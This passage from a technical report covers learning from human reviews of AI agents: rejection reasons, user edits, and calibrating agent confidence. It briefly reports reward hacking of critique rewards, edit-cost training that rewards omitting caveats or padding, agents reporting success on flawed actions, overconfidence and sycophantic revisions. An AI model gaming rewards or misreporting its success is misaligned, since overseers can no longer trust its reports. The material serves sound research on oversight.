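A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The two coders in the study by Baumann and colleagues agreed on 80 of 90 prompts, or 0.889. Their published kappa of 0.832 implies a chance agreement of about 0.34, since (0.889 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.83. If kappa is much lower than 0.832, the developer should look at the disagreements and rewrite the definitions. A high kappa doesn't prove that the coders are right about the user's motives, so the developer also needs to compare their labels with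 the reviewers' own answers.

Recording reasons takes reviewers little time if developers ask only about rejections. A reviewer who rejects 30 of 1,000 requests and takes five seconds to give each reason would spend two and a half minutes on them. Asking about the 970 approvals as well would add 81 minutes. If the reasons for rejections resembled Anthropic's figures for interruptions, about 6 of the 30 rejections would involve no complaint about the agent. Without recorded reasons, developers would count those 6 as the agent's mistakes.

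The more serious problem is that asking for a reason makes rejecting an action more work than approving it. In a hospital, the clinician does the extra work when overriding a warning. At an approval gate, the reviewer would do it when stopping an action, which is risky because reviewers already approve too many dangerous commands. The question should therefore come after the action is blocked and be easy to skip. Reviewers also have an incentive to answer, since in Claude Code a rejection with a comment lets the agent continue with better information. If the reviewer edits the action instead of rejecting it, the edit may show what was wrong.

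Many rejections will remain unexplained. They can still count in estimates of how often the agent succeeds, but they don't show which update to make.

### Turning a written reason into a training signal

A developer can use the reason for a rejection directly to correct a rule or add a line to a project's instructions. Training needs numbers, so a written reason has to be converted into a score or a change in the probability of particular actions.

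One approach uses written criticism to train a reward model, which scores another model's output. Some reward models compare two answers, write a critique of both and then name the better one. Developers often train them only on whether they named the answer that people preferred, which a model can get right half the time by guessing. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that even strong models often chose the right answer but wrote a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

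Wang and colleagues therefore also reward a critique for agreeing with one that a person wrote about the same pair of answers. Another model extracts the main points from both critiques and measures their overlap. The reward is

- −1 if the output has the wrong format,
- 0 if the model names the wrong answer,
- 1 if it names the right answer but its critique doesn't match the person's,
- 1 + λ if it names the right answer and the overlap score is above 0.5.

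The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the critique counts. In tests on two small models, training with this reward produced more accurate reward models than training on the choice alone.

The way the developer measures overlap matters. Recall is the share of the person's points that also appear in the model's critique, and precision is the share of the model's points that also appear in the person's. Wang and colleagues report that rewarding recall tends to cause reward hacking. Adding points can never lower recall, so a model can raise its score by listing many criticisms, some of which may match.

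Suppose a person made two points. A model that makes two points and matches one has a recall of 0.5 and a precision of 0.5. A model that lists 20 points and happens to include both of the person's has a perfect recall of 1, but a precision of only 0.1. Wang and colleagues use a combined score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The two-point critique scores 0.5, and the 20-point critique scores about 0.18. In a check on 49 hand-labelled examples, a version of recall was the most accurate way to tell good critiques from bad ones. It was accurate as long as no model was being trained to maximise it. This is a good reason to test a score under training before relying on it.

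Few people write detailed critiques, so Wang and colleagues also train another model on the examples that have critiques to predict the reward, and use it to score the rest. A developer could try the same with rejections, most of which will have no comment. But comments at an approval gate will usually be much shorter than the critiques in this research. The hospital comments that Aaron and colleagues studied averaged 25 characters, which leaves little to compare.

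Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a method that may need only a short comment. Composer is Cursor's own agent model for its code editor. During training, the agent attempts a task that may involve hundreds of tool calls and gets a single reward for all of them at the end. If it tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, it gets the error "Tool not found", chooses another and may still finish the task. The final reward barely reflects the mistake.

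To correct that one step, Cursor inserts a short hint just before it, such as a reminder of which tools are available. With the hint, the same model is less likely to choose the unavailable tool and more likely to choose a valid one. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, for that turn only. For example, if the model would choose the unavailable tool 60% of the time without the hint and 5% of the time with it, training pushes the 60% down towards 5%. The rest of the attempt still counts towards the ordinary reward.

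Cursor used this method for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but it doesn't report how much the hints improved the model compared with the rest of its training.

A reviewer's comment could serve as the hint. If a user rejects `git push` and writes "merge your colleague's changes first", the developer can insert that sentence before the rejected step and see what the model proposes. If the new proposal is better, the developer can use it as a training target. If the model proposes the same command again, the comment provides no training signal at that step.

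The category of the reason also affects whether a model should learn it permanently. "Never upload a file that contains a password" is worth teaching this way, but a model trained on "The code is frozen until Friday" could go on avoiding uploads long after the freeze ends, and in projects that never had one.

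## What an edit teaches that a yes or no does not

A rejection shows that something was wrong with an action or a draft, while an edit also shows what the user wanted instead. People who use writing and coding assistants produce edits as a by-product of their work, because they have to fix a draft before they can use it.

One edit gives a developer three signals. The edited version is an example for the model to imitate. It is also evidence of a preference, since the user chose it over the draft. Finally, the amount of change shows how far the draft fell short, so the developer can try to minimize it.

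Researchers usually measure the size of an edit with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. They count these changes in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

### One edited email

Suppose an agent drafts an email and waits for permission to send it. The draft reads "Dear Priya, I am pleased to report that the login bug is fixed. We will release on Tuesday." The user changes it to "Hi Priya, the login bug is fixed. We will release on Thursday." and sends it.

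The user replaced the greeting (1 word), deleted "I am pleased to report that" (6 words) and corrected the day (1 word). The word-level edit distance is 8, or 8/18 ≈ 0.44 per word of the draft. Each method below uses this edit differently.

| Method | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|
| Imitation | The request, with the edited email as the correct answer |
| Preference | The request, with the edited email ranked above the draft |
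| Cost | The request and the draft, with a cost of 8 |
| Written description | A note for future prompts: "In project updates, use an informal greeting and no filler" |

A log that records an edit as an acceptance, as Claude Code's does, would count the draft with the wrong date as a success.

The corrected date is useful for training only if the agent could have found it. If the release schedule was in the agent's files, imitating the edited email teaches the agent to use the schedule. If only the user knew the date, imitating the email may teach the agent to state dates it has no way of knowing.

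### Describing the preference in words

In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) introduced the approach of learning a written description of a user's preferences from their edits. Their framework, PRELUDE, assumes that a hidden preference such as "bullet points, brief" explains the edits, and that an agent that knew it would need few corrections. The preference can depend on the task, since the same person may write casually to friends and formally to a manager.

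Their method, CIPHER, learns these preferences without retraining the model:

1. Find the past tasks most similar to the new one, and retrieve the descriptions stored with them.
2. If there are several, have a language model combine them into one.
3. Add the description to the prompt and write the draft.
4. If the user changes little or nothing, store the same description with the new task. Otherwise, ask the model what preference would explain the edit, and store the answer.

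Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on 200 summaries and 200 emails, with GPT-4 as both the agent and a simulated user. When the agent learned nothing, the user made an average of 241 token changes per summary and 156 per email. The best versions of CIPHER reduced these averages by 31% and 73%, to 165 and 42. When the agent knew the user's true preference, the averages were 33 and 9, so CIPHER closed most of the gap for emails but just over a third of it for summaries.

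Matching preferences to tasks was essential. Two simpler methods inferred a single description of preferences for all kinds of documents, and their summaries needed 20% and 35% more editing than summaries produced with no learning at all.

The user can read and correct a written description, and the developer doesn't have to train a separate model for each person or repeat safety tests on each one. But a description can only help with tasks the model can already do.

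### Three ways to train on the same edit

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, kept the PRELUDE setup but retrained the model. Each record in their log contains a request with its context (*x*), the agent's draft (*y*) and the user's version (*y′*). If the user changes nothing, *y′* equals *y* and the edit cost is zero. The developer trains the model on this log. The agent then handles new requests, possibly from different users, and the goal is to minimize the total edit cost.

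In the formulas below, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model writes *y* in response to *x*, and π₀ is the model before training.

Imitation, which researchers call supervised fine-tuning, raises the average over the log of

log π(*y′* | *x*).

This makes the users' versions more probable and ignores the drafts.

For preferences, Misra and colleagues use a common method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). It raises the average of

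log σ( β × [ log( π(*y′* | *x*) / π₀(*y′* | *x*) ) − log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ) ] ).

The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. Before training, both ratios are 1 and σ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the edited email and halves the draft's, then with β = 0.5, σ gives 0.67. Training raises this value by increasing the edited email's ratio relative to the draft's.

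Learning from cost takes two steps. The developer first trains a predictor *f* to estimate the edit cost *c* of a draft by minimising the squared error (*f*(*x*, *y*) − *c*)². The agent then learns to write text that lowers the average of

*f*(*x*, *y*) + β × log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) ).

The first term is the predicted edit cost of the agent's own new text, and the second penalises moving far from the original model. Misra and colleagues make the predictor pessimistic by taking, for each text, the highest estimate among all the predictors that fit the log well. This way, the agent isn't rewarded for unusual text whose edit cost nobody has observed. Computing this is impractical for large models, so they analysed the edit-cost method mathematically but did not run it.

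### When each method should work

The analysis depends on how users edit. Misra and colleagues assume that

*q*(*y′* | *x*, *y*) / *q*(*y* | *x*, *y′*) = π\*(*y′* | *x*) / π\*(*y* | *x*),

where *q* is the probability that a user turns one version into the other. The ideal model π\* has the best balance of low edit cost and closeness to π₀. Suppose π\* is four times as likely to write the Thursday email as the Tuesday one. A user who sees the Tuesday email is then four times as likely to change it to the Thursday one as a user who sees the Thursday email is to do the reverse. The assumption allows users to make a text worse, but less often than they improve it.

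They also assume that the user has at least a probability γ of turning any draft into the ideal response. One round of editing then leaves at most 1 − γ of the distance between the agent's typical output and the ideal. Suppose the drafts start at a distance of 0.5, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If γ is 0.8, the edited versions are at most 0.1 from the ideal. If γ is 0.1, they could still be 0.45 away.

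Imitation therefore works best when users fix nearly everything at once. If they fix only one or two things at a time, the model learns to produce half-corrected text, and more of the same data won't help. The developer would have to collect new edits on the retrained model's output, retrain on those, and repeat.

DPO only needs the edited version to be better than the draft, not close to ideal, but the log must cover enough different kinds of text to show which differences matter. The method that learns from edit cost needs the least data when that cost depends on a few simple features and the original model already writes good responses fairly often.

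A developer usually won't know in advance which case applies. One option is to train a single model on the imitation and DPO objectives together. Another is to train several models and choose among them during use, with a rule that balances past results against the need to try each model enough times. At round *t*, the rule picks the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √( log *t* / times used ).

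Suppose α is 0.5 and 100 rounds have passed. Model A has an average cost of 0.50 over 20 uses, and model B has an average cost of 0.40 over 80 uses. The values are about 0.26 for A and 0.28 for B, so the rule picks A, which has the lower value because its average is less certain. If A keeps doing worse, the rule will pick it less and less often.

### Results with simulated users

Misra and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20,000 summaries or 10,000 emails. Another language model, Qwen3 32B, simulated the user by editing each draft to fit a hidden list of style preferences. It applied the whole list in one version of the log and only a random part of the list each time in the other. In the final test of 200 requests, it always applied the whole list. The table shows the average amount of editing per token of the draft, so lower is better. A value can exceed 1 if the user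 adds a lot of text.

| Training | Summaries, full edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, full edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both objectives together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation helped a lot when the log contained full edits and hardly at all when it contained partial ones, as the theory predicts. DPO was less predictable. It did well on emails, but on fully edited summaries it did worse than no training. Its advantage over imitation on partially edited summaries disappeared when a different model simulated the user in the test (0.78 against 0.77).

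Choosing during use was not the best method in any column, but it avoided very bad results. Its largest shortfall from the best method, averaged over three runs, was 0.159, compared with 0.577 for imitation and 0.870 for DPO. Training on both objectives together did almost as well, at 0.161, and the difference was much smaller than the variation between runs. The experiment is therefore better evidence for combining signals than for any particular way of combining them.

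These averages partly hide some faults. The models trained with DPO, alone or combined with imitation, tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. The researchers cut off the repetition before measuring edit cost, but real users would have had to delete it. The combined model also sometimes applied the wrong user's style, such as writing questions and answers for a user who wanted emojis and foreshadowing.

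The main limitation is that no people took part. The simulated user knew its preferences exactly, read every draft and never got tired. All the preferences concerned style, so the results don't show whether edits can teach an agent to get its facts right.

### What edits leave out

Real users often leave a draft unedited once it is good enough. In a test by Gao and colleagues, three people left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited. In a separate test, seven people compared CIPHER's summaries with those of an agent that knew the true preference, and CIPHER won only 23.7% of the time. The samples were small and didn't overlap, but they suggest that many unedited summaries could have been better. Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of PRELUDE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*. If a user accepts one draft that meets 65% of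 the preferences and another that meets all of them, PRELUDE scores both the same because neither was edited.

The draft also influences what the user writes. In an example from Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, an agent wrongly summarises an article about hot dogs as a list of questions and answers. The simulated user wants a text for young children, so it simplifies the words and adds "yummy" but keeps the questions and answers. A method that learns from this edit could infer that the user likes that format.

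Missing content is harder to fix than visible mistakes. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 real conversations between patients and doctors, in which AI-drafted replies frequently skipped follow-up questions. If doctors correct only the sentences they see, a model trained on their edits won't learn to ask those questions.

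Users may also abandon a bad draft and start again, so a collection of edits contains mostly drafts that were worth fixing. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that overall use of AI drafts was only 19.4% among 75 health professionals in New York. An unused draft isn't always bad, though, since the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that got no reply. Developers should therefore record whether the user discarded the draft and wrote something else. That replacement is especially valuable because the draft probably influenced it less than it would have influenced an edit. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues applied this principle in their own test by having the user and the agent write separately.

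Some edits make a text worse. A user may replace a correct figure with one they misremember, and both imitation and DPO would then teach the model the mistake. Later evidence can expose some bad edits, for example a failed test or the removal of the edited code within a month.

Finally, the length of an edit is a poor measure of how serious the problem was. In the email to Priya, seven of the eight changes were matters of style, and the other corrected a wrong date that could have misled her. *MindCopilot* (2026) gives the example of correcting a temperature from 273 K to 298 K, which changes only a few characters but may change the answer to a physics problem. A small edit to a command can matter far more, since adding one word turns the destructive `rm -rf /` into the routine `rm -rf dist/`. Developers should label the severity of an edit separately, at least for changes to facts, numbers,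 recipients and file paths.

### What a low edit cost can reward

These gaps matter most when an agent learns only to minimise how much people edit its work, because it can do that by writing text that people leave unchanged for the wrong reasons.

Suppose an agent's reports include a 12-word caveat about missing data. A quarter of users delete it, which adds an average of 0.25 × 12 = 3 words of edits per report. When the agent leaves it out, only 10% of users notice and write it themselves, which adds an average of 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 words. Training to minimise edits would favour leaving the caveat out, even though three-quarters of users keep it when they see it. It would also favour vague text. "We will release soon" needs no correction if the date changes, but it gives Priya less information.

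Dividing the number of changes by the length of the draft, as Misra and colleagues do in their experiments, creates the opposite incentive, to write longer drafts. If the agent adds 62 words of harmless padding that the user leaves in, the same 8 changes to the email come to 8/80 = 0.10 per word instead of 0.44. Both measures also favor text that is hard to change, since a tangled function that the user is afraid to touch scores zero, the same as a perfect one.

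There is little direct evidence of how strong these effects are, because Misra and colleagues didn't run the cost method. Indirect evidence shows that edit cost is a poor measure of quality. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues gave simulated agents different parts of a user's true preferences and compared the accuracy of those preferences with the resulting edit cost. The correlation was −0.43, where −1 would mean edit cost tracked accuracy perfectly. When the simulated user wrote each text from scratch instead of editing the draft, the correlation weakened to −0.09.

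Counting the changes between two answers can be misleading, because two good answers can share very few words. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues had a model write two haiku about hot dogs from the same prompt, and turning the first into the second took 17 changes. Turning the first into an ordinary sentence took 16, so by this measure it was closer to the sentence than to the other haiku.

Some pressure towards shorter text would be welcome, because AI-drafted replies to patients are generally longer than those clinicians write themselves, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. Measuring how much people edit a draft also leaves out the time they spend reading. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* was a study of 122 physicians, in which access to AI drafts was associated with more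 time spent reading messages and no change in the time spent replying.

A developer can add a penalty for the effort of reading a draft. *Edit Discovery in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets the effort of checking a response according to its length, from a quarter of the standard effort for very short responses to four times the standard for very long ones. A penalty like this would reduce the reward for padding, but it would also strengthen the incentive to leave out the caveat. To correct for that, the developer needs to check separately whether drafts contain what the user needs, for example by comparing a sample of them with texts that users wrote without seeing a draft.

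## Turning the log into calibrated confidence

Developers can ask an agent to state the probability that each action it proposes will succeed. They can then use the decision log to help judge how far to trust those probabilities. An agent's confidence is calibrated if the actions it rates at 0.80 succeed 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level.

### Measuring the gap

The usual check is a reliability table. A developer sorts past actions into bins by stated confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its success rate. The table below covers an invented log of 1,000 actions. For now, we assume the developer knows the true result of every action, even those the reviewer rejected.

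| Actions | Stated confidence | Approval rate | Success rate | Gap between confidence and success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions in each bin:

ECE = 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.07.

This agent is overconfident in every bin, by seven percentage points on average.

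Confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. Across the whole log, 81.5% of actions succeed, so an agent that gave every action a confidence of 0.815 would have an ECE of zero. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a constant guess is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which actions will fail.

Developers therefore need at least one other measure. The Brier score is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The agent in the table scores 0.136, which is better than the constant guess's 0.151, even though the agent's ECE is worse. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A constant guess gets 0.5, a perfect ranking gets 1, and the agent in the table gets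 0.71.

In real systems, confidence scores can be well calibrated but nearly useless for telling successes from failures. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) compares ways of estimating confidence for small coding models. For DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B on Python tasks, recalibrated scores based on the model's own token probabilities had an ECE of 0.002 but an AUROC of only 0.52. Another method, ARP, had a worse ECE (0.040) but a much better AUROC (0.784), so a developer choosing by ECE alone would have picked the less useful method.

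ECE also depends on how the developer chooses the bins, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method looks best. Small bins add noise. If a bin holds 20 actions with a true success rate of 90%, chance alone moves the observed rate by about five percentage points on average. With many such bins, even a perfectly calibrated agent would have an ECE of about 0.05.

### Three ways to correct confidence

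The common correction methods convert stated confidence into corrected confidence. The developer fits the conversion on one part of the log and tests it on another. Two of the methods use the log-odds of a probability *p*, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which are zero when *p* is 0.5, positive above it and negative below it.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single number *T*, the temperature, and turns the result back into a probability. The developer chooses the *T* that makes the recorded successes and failures most likely. A *T* above 1 pulls every confidence towards 0.5. For the log in the table, the best *T* is about 1.38, which changes 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 to 0.89, 0.73 and 0.57. The ECE falls from 0.07 to about 0.02. Most of the remaining error is in the lowest bin, because its real success rate is below 0.5 and no temperature can move 0.60 that low.

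Platt scaling removes that limit by adding a second number:

corrected log-odds = *A* × log-odds + *B*.

Here the best fit is about *A* = 0.92 and *B* = −0.50. A confidence of 0.60 has log-odds of 0.405, so the corrected log-odds are 0.92 × 0.405 − 0.50 ≈ −0.13, or a probability of 0.47. The other two confidences become 0.90 and 0.68, and the ECE falls below 0.01.

Isotonic regression requires only that corrected confidence never falls as stated confidence rises, without assuming a particular formula. The developer lists the observed success rates in order of stated confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the rate drops. The rates in the table already rise from 0.45 to 0.70 to 0.90, so they become the corrected values. Suppose the log also had 50 actions with a stated confidence of 0.70, of which 20 succeeded. Their success rate of 0.40 is lower than the 0.45 of the group with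 the next lower stated confidence, so the two groups would merge and share the value (45 + 20) / (100 + 50) ≈ 0.43.

Isotonic regression's flexibility helps when the agent's errors follow an odd pattern and there is plenty of data. With little data, it copies chance variation into the corrected values, so Platt scaling is usually safer.

These corrections bring the agent's stated confidence closer to its actual success rate, but they don't make the agent better at spotting its own failures. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models estimated whether patches written by the same models would solve 100 difficult software tasks.

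| Model | Average estimate | Real success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling GPT-5.2 Codex to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced its ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Applying Platt scaling to its ordinary estimates reduced the ECE to 0.01. But those estimates had an AUROC of 0.58, and Platt scaling keeps their order, so the corrected numbers still gave little help in choosing which patches to check. For the other two models, the bug-finding prompt also seemed to improve the ranking, although 100 tasks were too few to be sure.

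### Why approvals are the wrong label

Every correction depends on what the developer counts as a success. Approvals are tempting because the log has so many of them.

Judged by approvals, the agent in the first table looks underconfident. It gives a confidence of 0.60 to actions that reviewers approve 92% of the time. Fitting its confidence to approvals would raise the three values to about 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92. A reliability table based on approvals would then look perfect, while the error against real success would be

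0.7 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.47 = 0.155.

The correction has more than doubled the true calibration error, from 0.07 to 0.155. The Brier score rises to 0.170, which is worse than the constant guess. AUROC stays at 0.71 because the actions are still ranked in the same order, so a developer who monitored only AUROC would not notice the harm. It is greatest for actions that fail more often than they succeed, where the user most needs a warning but the agent's confidence is now 0.92.

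Approvals are the right label for predicting whether a particular user will say yes to an action. Ou (2026), in *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning*, trains a permission model to make this prediction. The prediction can save the user some interruptions, but the agent shouldn't present it as the chance that the action will work.

Outcome labels, which come from an action's later results, can mislead too. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes agents that wrote code to carry out tasks in business software. The software returned an error for a malformed request but not for a poor choice or a breach of company policy, and the agents almost always reported success. If a developer labels every command that runs without an error as a success, the agent's confidence will match the rate at which its code runs. A better label might require that the tests pass and the change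 is still in place after 30 days, though this label takes longer to collect. Some actions, such as listing files, have no separate result worth measuring, so the developer can use the result of the whole task instead.

### Estimating what nobody reviewed

The first table assumed that every action had a known result, but a real log has selective labels, with no results for rejected actions and no human decisions for automatically allowed ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues described this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases that defendant, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample.

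If reviewers always reject one kind of command, collecting more of the same data will never show its results, and a model trained on the log has to predict them from other commands. According to *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), such predictions may be wrong, and having the model hand over cases when its confidence is low doesn't easily solve the problem, because nobody can check its accuracy on cases without labels.

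A random audit sample fills the gap for automatically allowed actions, once the developer weights each reviewed case by one divided by its chance of review:

estimated share unacceptable = (1/*N*) × sum of (*y* / π) over the reviewed cases.

*N* is the total number of actions, *y* is 1 for an unacceptable action and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the case is reviewed.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions. The software shows 1,000 of them to reviewers, who reject 100. It allows the other 9,000 automatically, and an audit of a random 2% finds that 9 of 180 are unacceptable. Each audited action stands for 1/0.02 = 50 actions, so the estimate is

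(100 × 1 + 9 × 50) / 10,000 = 550 / 10,000 = 5.5%.

Without the weights, the developer would get a wrong estimate. Pooling all the reviewed cases gives 109 / 1,180, or 9.2%, which is too high because it overrepresents the risky actions that the software selected for review. Assuming that everything allowed automatically was fine gives 100 / 10,000, or 1%, which is too low.

The estimate is rough because each unacceptable action in the audit adds half a percentage point. Sampling error alone gives a 95% range of about 3.4% to 9.3%. The developer can narrow this range by auditing a larger share of the actions where problems are likely, for example 20% of low-confidence actions and 2% of the rest, and weighting the audited actions by 5 and 50 respectively.

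The same weights work in a reliability table if two conditions hold, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls conditional missingness at random and strict overlap. The first means that, among cases with the same recorded details, the choice of which to review does not depend on whether they are acceptable. Random selection guarantees this. The second means that every kind of case has a real chance of review, which is guaranteed by auditing at least a small share of each kind.

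Approved actions in an ordinary log are often a biased sample, because reviewers use information that the log doesn't contain. For example, a reviewer may reject an upload because of something a colleague said. The approved uploads are then safer than rejected ones with the same recorded details, so predictions based on their results would make the rejected ones look safer than they were. Developers can sometimes run a sample of rejected actions in a sandbox to see what would have happened, but they can't test an email to a customer this way.

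Asking the user only about actions where the permission model has low confidence can miss changes in what the user would accept. In Ou's simulation, questions about a kind of action stopped once the model's confidence was high, so later changes went undetected. Choosing the same number of questions at random gave 78.4% accuracy, against 76.5% for choosing them by low confidence. The difference was small and noisy, but it favours keeping some random reviews even where the model's confidence is high.

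### How often reviewers are wrong

The 5.5% estimate counts all 100 rejected actions as unacceptable and all 900 approved ones as acceptable, but real reviewers sometimes make mistakes. To correct the estimate, the developer needs the share of acceptable actions that reviewers approve (*t*) and the share of unacceptable actions that they approve (*f*).

Known cases measure both directly. Suppose a developer mixes 200 acceptable and 100 unacceptable test requests into the normal flow, and reviewers approve 190 and 40 of them. Then *t* is 0.95 and *f* is 0.40, with a margin of about ten points either way on *f*. Rearranging the earlier formula for the approval rate gives the share of acceptable requests:

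*a* = (approval rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*) = (0.90 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40) ≈ 0.91.

About 91 of the 1,000 requests were unacceptable, and the overall estimate barely changes, from 5.5% to 5.4%.

The formula is unreliable when reviewers can hardly tell good requests from bad ones. With the rates from the earlier example based on Anthropic's testers (*t* = 0.97, *f* = 0.864), it gives an estimate of 660 unacceptable requests out of 1,000. Lowering *f* to 0.80 changes the estimate to 412. With reviewers like these, carefully re-examining a random sample of their decisions is better than correcting them with a formula.

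Having several people judge the same requests helps when the developer has no known answers. Suppose three people independently judge each of 1,000 requests, 90% of which are acceptable, with the same *t* of 0.95 and *f* of 0.40. About 22 requests will get three rejections. If every request had the same chance of rejection, only about one would. The excess shows that some requests are worse than others. The developer can estimate *a*, *t* and *f* together from the numbers of requests with zero, one, two and three approvals, but not from a single approval rate.

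When all three reviewers make the same mistake, as with `npm run analyze`, this method counts it as evidence that the command is acceptable. Only known cases reveal such mistakes, so a developer should use both methods.

### Too few rejections

At a 97% approval rate, 1,000 decisions include only 30 rejections. If the developer divides the decisions into ten equal bins, each bin will have about three rejections. Three rejections in 100 decisions are compatible with a true rejection rate anywhere from about 1% to 8.5%, so the developer can't distinguish a bin with a true approval rate of 99% from one with a rate of 92%.

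Measuring a 3% rejection rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,100 decisions per bin, or 11,000 for ten bins. Not every logged decision is useful, because some rejections are about timing or a user's change of mind. A developer with a few hundred decisions should use two or three wide bins, or a correction with only one or two numbers to fit. Careful outcome labels on a few hundred actions may be more informative than thousands of approvals, since failures are more common than rejections. In the first table, 185 actions fail but reviewers reject only 30.

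### Confidence over a long task

Calibrated confidence in each action doesn't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps whose success depends on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is right for each, and multiplying them gives 0.25 for the task. But the real chance of completing the task is 0.5 if both steps succeed on heads, and zero if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

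This problem grows with the number of steps. If ten steps each succeed 95% of the time, multiplying their probabilities gives 0.60, but the true chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95, depending on how the failures overlap. A developer who wants a confidence estimate for the whole task should ask for it directly and fit it to the results of whole tasks.

The strongest recent evidence on how well agents do this comes from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which gave five openly available models 646 hard questions, most requiring long web searches, and ran each question eight times per model. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

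| Point in the task | Average confidence | Real success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | at most 0.60 |
| Finished | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

The agents were badly overconfident both halfway through a search and at the end. At the end, confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, so a correction such as Platt scaling could make it very useful. Halfway through, it did little to distinguish searches that would succeed from those that would fail, and a correction would mostly lower the numbers towards 31%. Averaging confidence over time or adding four measures based on token probabilities barely helped.

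Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of attempts contained at least one explicit change, such as a decision to try a different approach, and attempts averaged 8.5 changes. Confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to whether the answer is correct if the agent soon abandons that line. After the last change, confidence tracked correctness more closely.

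Coding may be different, because earlier commands alter files and limit what the agent can do next. On 89 command-line tasks, three of the models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 halfway through. Kaddour and colleagues found lower halfway AUROCs in their coding tasks, between 0.51 and 0.64. Their estimates came from a separate copy of the model that read the work so far but couldn't run code, whereas the agents in the command-line tasks saw the output of their own commands. That could explain the difference, although the tasks and models also differed.

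Developers can also train an agent to state better confidence. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model at each step according to

reward = 1 − (*c* − *Y*)²,

where *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 if the whole task later succeeds and 0 if it fails. This reward favours honesty. If the true chance of success is 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns only 0.43.

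In simulated household tasks, versions of this training cut the ECE from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 without reducing the success rate. Much of that gain came from the agent learning that failure is common. Its average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. The training also improved how the agent ranked steps by confidence. Of the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, 56% to 66% led to success, up from 49% before training. The agent became better at recognising tasks it would probably fail, but did not detectably improve at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

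Long tasks also need separate reliability tables for different stages. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### What a complaint does to an agent's confidence

An agent's confidence can change when a user objects, even if the objection contains no information. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this with five Gemini models. The models judged whether fixed pieces of code met each of a task's requirements, received a complaint that gave no failing case, and then judged the same requirements again. The comparison covers 10,323 requirement checks from 634 coding turns.

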